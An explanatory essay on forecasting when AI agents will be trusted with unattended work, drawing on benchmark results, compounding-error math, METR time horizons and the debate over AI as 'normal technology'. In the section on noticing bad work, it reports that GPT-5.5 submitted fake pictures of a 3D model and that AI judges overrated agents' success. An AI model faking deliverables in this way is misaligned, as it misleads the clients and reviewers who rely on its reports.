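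| Date | Best agent's score | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) | 38 |
| November 2026 | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) | About 99 |

Some accounts of the July result give 16.1%, or 35 successes out of 218 projects, because American export controls had interrupted the test before Fable 5 could attempt all 240. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8%, which fits 38 successes out of 240. The November figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which also gives scores of about 21% for two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

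A sixteenfold rise in 13 months is faster than anything in the older cases, and it also lowers the cost of an acceptable project. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. If it used the full amount every time, a 15.8% success rate would mean a cost of about $950 per acceptable project, more than the $600 that the average project was worth. At 41.3%, the cost would be about $360. These estimates are rough, since the agents may succeed mostly on the cheaper projects, and they leave out the cost of having a person sort the good deliveries from the bad.

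FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition launched in October 2026, applies a similar standard to programming. On SWE-bench, a change to a program passes if it satisfies automatic tests. FrontierCode measures whether the project's maintainers would accept the change, so code that works but is needlessly complicated can fail. Husain and colleagues had complained of needless complexity in Devin's work, some of which they called "code soup". Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored almost the same on SWE-bench Verified two years before, but FrontierCode's standard is much stricter.

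Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, drew the third test's tasks from its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a first round in October 2026 with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders applied the standards they expect of colleagues, and a model earned credit for each requirement it met. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models met about 65% of the requirements.

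In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) found that Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% in the November round, but no model reached the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings.

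Fable 5.2 did 41% of the Remote Labor Index's jobs to a professional's standard, but none of those in Epoch's test. Part of the difference is in who judges the work. A freelance client accepts work that meets the brief, while an employer also expects staff to know things nobody wrote in it, such as which finding readers will care about. Epoch's tasks are also few and come from one small organisation, while the Remote Labor Index covers 23 fields. The index is therefore better evidence about paid work in general, and Epoch's test is better evidence about replacing an employee.

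### How errors build up

Computer tasks are long, and the first companies to try Claude's computer use gave it jobs of dozens and sometimes hundreds of steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes at different steps are independent, the chance that all n steps succeed is

P = pⁿ

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | Under 0.01% |
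| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would fail about four in ten 50-step jobs. To finish nine in ten, it would need to get each step right about 99.8% of the time.

The formula assumes that one mistake ruins the job. People make mistakes all day at a computer and mostly notice and undo them. Suppose that an agent gets a step wrong with probability e, notices the mistake with probability d, and can then undo it and try again. Its chance S of getting the step right in the end is the chance of succeeding at once plus the chance of noticing a failure and succeeding later:

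S = (1 − e) + e × d × S, which gives S = (1 − e) ÷ (1 − e × d)

An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps finishes 61% of 50-step jobs. If it notices and fixes half of its errors, it finishes 78%, and if it fixes 90% of them, it finishes 95%. An agent that makes errors on 10% of steps but fixes 99% of them also finishes 95%. Improving an agent's ability to check its own work can therefore help with long jobs as much as making each step more accurate.

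There is some evidence that agents recover in this way. Claude's OSWorld score in 2024 rose from 14.9% to 22.0% when testers allowed it more steps, and OpenAI saw the same effect in its own model. Some of that gain must have come from tasks that had run out of steps. In the Center for AI Safety's later tests on the Remote Labor Index, a second agent played a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent faulty work back until it accepted the result or the money ran out. The centre credits this checking with turning larger budgets into better work.

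Agents are weak at noticing bad work. When the centre tried AI judges in place of people, the AI judges overrated GPT-5.5's success almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of its 3D model, and only someone who opened the 3D model could tell. The models Epoch tested preferred their own output to better human work. An agent with that bias will approve its own mistakes, and a checker built on a similar model may share the bias.

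A project's length affects an agent's chance of success less than the formula suggests. In the Remote Labor Index, the projects that took people longest were not reliably the hardest for agents, although longer programming tasks do tend to be harder. The likely reason is that agents fail many projects because they lack one skill, such as using a specialised design program, however short the project is. If so, mistakes are far from independent, and extra steps add little risk once an agent has the skill.

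### Where people still check

Repair works only for mistakes that can be undone, and Operator's safeguards reflected this limit. The agent could search and fill in pages alone, but it was supposed to ask before any significant action, such as placing an order or sending an email. It handed the browser to the user for passwords and payments, and refused bank transfers. On email and financial sites, the user had to watch it work. Creating a playlist probably did not count as a significant action, so minor actions could take effect without review from January 2025, two years and four months after ACT-1. Operator was in checked use for purchases and messages at its release.

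Watching an agent work takes more of the user's time than any other kind of check. When a task takes 40 minutes, a user who follows every click saves no effort, just as a safety driver in a self-driving car saves none. Approving one or two decisive steps takes seconds, and the agent can do the rest unsupervised.

Software teams can check an agent's work at the end instead, because the agent works on a separate copy of the program and nothing changes for customers until someone accepts the result. Cognition's first announcement described Devin as completing tasks "for you to review". The company now also sells Devin Oncall, which starts investigating by itself when a system raises an alert, then helps the team diagnose and fix the fault. No dated public record shows when customers first let a coding agent's changes go live without a person's approval. The lag from Devin's demo to that point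 may be at least two years and eight months, still well short of the older cases' median of four and a half years to unattended use.

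## What the record implies for forecasts of AI agents

If trends in test scores continue, AI agents will be able to do a week's skilled work by the late 2020s. The history of electricity and computers suggests that most workplaces will take much longer to hand that work over to them. The lags in the older AI cases help show which kinds of task fit each pattern.

### The case for slow change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University make the best-known case for slow change in "AI as Normal Technology", their Knight First Amendment Institute essay of April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its largest economic effects to take decades. Their argument has five steps:

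1. A new method, such as a better language model, has no effect on the economy until someone builds a product with it, people adopt the product, and firms reorganise around it.
2. Developers can improve a system quickly only where failures are cheap. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed a few hours. Self-driving cars also improve by practising, but that took over two decades because each round of practice put people at risk.
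3. Much of what an organisation knows about its own work is unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the learning in each industry or even each firm.
4. Firms gain little until they reorganise. Productivity figures barely registered electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines.
5. These limits lie outside the AI system, so a better model does not remove them.

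Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, argues from the second step that if developers can learn what to fix only from real use, each round of progress has to wait until people have put the previous one to work.

As evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor list about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these programs use simple statistical methods that are decades old. The eye-screening program IDx-DR also fits their account, because it was still rare in American clinics five years after its authorisation.

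Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits low-stakes, reversible tasks less well. Within two weeks of OpenAI opening image input to programmers, the drawing company tldraw had a public tool that turned sketches into web pages. They allow for such cases in their essay, writing that language models have made translation programs fairly trivial to build.

### The case for speed

People have taken up AI faster than earlier technologies. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 40% of American employees used AI at work, up from 20% two years earlier. According to the report, the internet took about five years to reach the adoption level that AI reached in two, and personal computers took 20 years to spread from early buyers to most American homes.

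Businesses also seem willing to hand over whole tasks. Appel and colleagues classified requests to Anthropic's model, Claude, and found that 77% of those from businesses' own software were what they call automation, in which Claude completes a task with little discussion. The share was about half for conversations in the Claude app. The classification doesn't cover what happened to the answers, so a person may have checked every one. Anthropic also sells the service it was measuring.

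General models already spare companies from training a new system for each task, and supporters of fast forecasts expect agents to shorten the later steps too. Second Thoughts suggests that earlier technologies forced firms to rearrange jobs, whereas an agent might adapt to the job as it is, so early adopters could out-compete cautious firms. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar argument that very capable systems could learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems. Language models drafted most of that RAND review, and the researchers checked it.

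The older cases can't test this argument, because none of their systems could install itself. Some evidence counts against it for current agents. Appel and colleagues found that complex uses depend on giving the model the right background information, and that some firms may first have to reorganise their data at considerable cost. This is the problem of unwritten knowledge that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

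### Replies from both sides

Narayanan and Kapoor reply in a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that "deployment is not diffusion", because people don't necessarily use a tool they have access to. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, but apparently had only 200 million a year later. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

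The thinking models also show that such a barrier can fall suddenly. GPT-5, released in August 2025, picks the kind of model for the user, and the guide reports that it dramatically increased the use of thinking models. Users did not have to learn anything, as was also true when Google replaced its translation system. Low use may therefore reflect an awkward product more than users' slowness to change their habits.

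A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI to personal computers and instead compares it to social media, search engines and smartphones, which took years to spread. It also objects that surveys of adults miss businesses that connect their own software to a model. Its best example is programming, where some companies now write little code by hand and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote about 90% of its own code. But the reply concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

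Programming is good evidence against the essay, which in 2025 called AI's effect on real software work modest. But it is an unusually easy case, because the people who build the agents are programmers themselves, automatic tests catch many mistakes, and nobody needs a licence to change a program. The speed of deployment in programming is a fair guide to other tasks with those features, but a poor one to medicine.

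### Tracing the Safety Report's two figures

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a lag of one to four years for coding assistants, citing a 2024 survey by Liang, Yang and Myers on the usability of programming assistants. For healthcare it gives three to five extra years, citing a 2022 Brookings Institution article, "Why Is AI Adoption in Health Care Lagging?" Neither title suggests a study that measured lags.

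The publication dates also limit what either source could have observed. GitHub Copilot had been on general sale for at most two and a half years when the survey appeared, so the four-year end of the range must be measured from an earlier tool, such as Deep TabNine in 2019, or be an estimate. The older cases can't be used to check the coding figure, because their only date for routine use of code completion comes from the Safety Report itself.

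The healthcare figure of three to five years looks too short for widespread use, and seven years is a better minimum. Three to five years is about right for regulatory approval. IDx-DR received it two years after scoring at expert level, and Oxipit's chest X-ray software received it four to five years after CheXNet. Widespread use took longer. Automated eye screening was still rare in the United States seven years after IDx-DR's score, and Vara's mammogram software took about seven years from its first clinical cases to reach roughly half of German screening, with radiologists still checking its results.

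### How long a task an agent can finish

The most widely used measure of agents' progress comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that the model has a predicted 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR runs each one six times.

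METR then fits a curve to the results. If h is the 50% horizon and t is the time a person needs for a task, the model's chance of success is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the longest task that a model completes with probability P:

t = h × ((1 − P) ÷ P)^(1 ÷ b)

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. The Safety Report puts the 80% horizon of the best models at that time at 25 minutes. These figures give b ≈ 0.81, from which the rest of the table follows. The last two columns show how long success on tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes would take to rise from 50% to each level if horizons doubled every seven months, the average from 2019 to 2025, or every four months.

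| Success rate | Longest task | Months to reach this rate, doubling every 7 months | Months, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 17 | 10 |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 27 | 16 |
| 99% | 30 seconds | 57 | 33 |

On the seven-month trend, an agent that completes a task half the time would take almost five years to reach 99% reliability. That is close to the older cases' median of four and a half years from demo to unattended use. Each further nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, would take about two and a half years, roughly the pace of Andrej Karpathy's two or three nines in five years at Tesla.

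The agreement may be luck, because the last two rows extend the curve beyond METR's published figures. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, which would require many more very short tasks, though it expects higher reliability to follow a similar trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also found that the curve has the wrong shape at the short end. It used 228 tasks and 26 models, and estimated that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

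The 80% horizon is more useful than the 50% horizon for forecasting deployment. By the earlier cost rule, dropping the human check saves money only if the error rate is below the cost of a check divided by the cost of an error. An uncaught error must therefore cost less than two checks at a 50% failure rate, less than five at 20%, and less than a hundred at 1%. In the invented contract example, an error cost about 133 times as much as a check, so even 99% reliability would not be enough. The Safety Report also says that 80% probably falls short of what many professional settings require for autonomous use.

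Some tasks can be ready for automation sooner than an average success rate suggests. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company that can identify the reliable third can automate those tasks without waiting for the average to rise.

### The latest measurements

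Since then, models have improved faster than METR can measure them. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. But people had been timed on only 5 of those 31 tasks, and the other times are estimates.

In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and at the lower end the model would have been barely better than its predecessor.

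In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon measurements and warned that its own tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The leading models in late 2026 probably have horizons longer than 16 hours, but nobody can give a precise figure.

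A 16-hour horizon would not mean an agent can do two days of an employee's work. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, so it is fairer to compare the agent with a new hire or a freelancer who knows nothing about the company. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. None of the six models Hong tested on real work from Epoch AI met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

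### A procedure for forecasting deployment

The older cases suggest four steps for forecasting when agents will do a task:

1. **Name the milestone, the market and the share.** "Driverless taxis have arrived" has been true in parts of Phoenix since 2020, but Waymo still drives only about one in 10,000 American miles.
2. **Choose past cases by the cost of an error and the approval needed.** Chest X-ray software and Google Translate both used neural networks, but that similarity would not have helped anyone predict when either could work unsupervised.
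3. **Set a range from the shortest lag to the longest, counting from the latest milestone already reached.** Cases that are still waiting give minimums, so the late end often has to stay open.
4. **Adjust for general models.** If an agent on sale can already do the task, leave out the years that earlier systems spent waiting for a good enough model. Keep the time for trials, approval, insurance and buying equipment.

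Forecasts should be about the task rather than the system in the demo. The older cases took four and a half years to reach unattended use. If horizons keep doubling every seven months, they will grow about 200-fold in that time. By then, a newer model will almost certainly have replaced the one in the demo.

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when more than half of American companies that keep customer records in software will let an agent enter notes from sales calls without anyone reviewing each entry. Adept's 2022 video showed an agent doing similar work in Salesforce. A wrong entry does little harm, and no regulator is involved.

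The forecast starts from January 2025, when OpenAI's Operator could probably take minor actions like this without review. Translation and synthetic speech became routine on release, coding assistants took one to four years, and phone booking has no published share after eight years. If agents had become routine as quickly as translation and speech, they would have reached the milestone already, but no count shows that they have. The forecast therefore runs from 2027 to at least 2033, with a middle estimate of about 2029, four years after the start.

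General models have already made capable agents available, and the seller of the records program can switch the feature on for existing customers. Both favour an earlier date. But the coding figure is for use with checks, and removing the checks takes longer, so 2029 seems a reasonable compromise.

Reading chest X-rays is a licensed task, and a radiologist must sign the report on every one taken in an American hospital. Two questions are when the FDA will let software report clearly normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, and when software will report more than half of those X-rays that way.

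The starting point is June 2026, when the FDA gave Breakthrough Device Designation to First Read, Aidoc's report-drafting tool. This is a cautious choice, because counting from an earlier research demo would give earlier dates. The lag to authorisation for unattended use was about two years for eye screening, four and a half for chest X-rays in Europe and seven for mammograms.

The closest cases for forecasting routine use of AI agents are eye screening and the older mammogram software. Eye screening was still rare five years and eight months after authorisation. The mammogram software took 12 years to reach 74% of American mammograms, with Medicare paying extra for it.

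| Forecast | Starting point | Lags in similar cases | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales notes: routine unattended use | January 2025 | 0, 1 to 4, and more than 8 years | 2027 to 2033 or later, middle about 2029 |
| Normal chest X-rays: US authorisation for unattended use | June 2026 | 2, 4.5 and 7 years | Mid-2028 to mid-2033 |
| Normal chest X-rays: routine unattended use | Authorisation, mid-2028 to mid-2033 | More than 5.7 years, and 12 years | 2034 to 2045 or later |

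General models change the X-ray dates less than the office date. A model that can describe everything on an X-ray replaces the dozens of single-finding programs that radiology would otherwise need, but it does not shorten trials or give insurers the claims history they need to set a price. An American insurer offering to cover unsupervised reports would be a good reason to bring the X-ray dates forward.

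Each of these ranges rests on two or three past cases, so they are starting points. They cover only normal X-rays. No system in the older cases has permission to report on every X-ray by itself, so the record has no end date for that step.

### When two forecasts years apart are both right

Forecasts often seem to conflict because they are about different milestones. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, perhaps only inside the company that built it, when it is used in widely available products, and when it measurably affects society. In their example, a researcher who expects artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

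Geoffrey Hinton was broadly right in 2016 about how soon neural networks would match radiologists in tests, and anyone who predicted record numbers of radiology training posts for 2025 was right too. Similarly, an AI agent might write better X-ray reports than most radiologists by 2027, and hospitals might still not use it unsupervised until 2034 or later.

Forecasts can differ because of how the question is worded, as well as because they refer to different milestones. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, but the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. They attribute some of this 69-year gap to the time needed for deployment, but also list it as an example of how wording affects answers. Wording is probably the larger cause, since even automated driving, the slowest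 of the older cases, took only 25 years to go from a cross-country demo to driverless public rides.

### Harm can come before routine use

An employer needs an agent to succeed nearly every time, but an attacker may need it to succeed only once. If an agent has a 5% chance of breaking into a system on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is

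1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

No company would employ an agent that fails 19 times in 20. But an attacker who can easily retry without being caught loses little from the failures, so an agent at the demo stage may already be good enough for an attack. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend basing safety and security measures on what AI systems can do, while labour policy can wait for observed changes in jobs and productivity.

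Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their guide that both the benefits and the risks of AI come from its deployment, which gives governments and firms time to act between a new capability and its effects. This is a good argument about job losses, which require many employers to adopt a tool. It is weaker for misuse, where one user is enough, and for AI developers, who can use a new agent in their own research before anyone else has access. Sarma and colleagues note that if such agents sped up AI research, outsiders might see little of it.

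Accidents can also happen before a technology is in routine use. In December 2025, when Waymo's cars accounted for a tiny share of American driving, a power cut in San Francisco led so many of them to request help at once that they blocked intersections.
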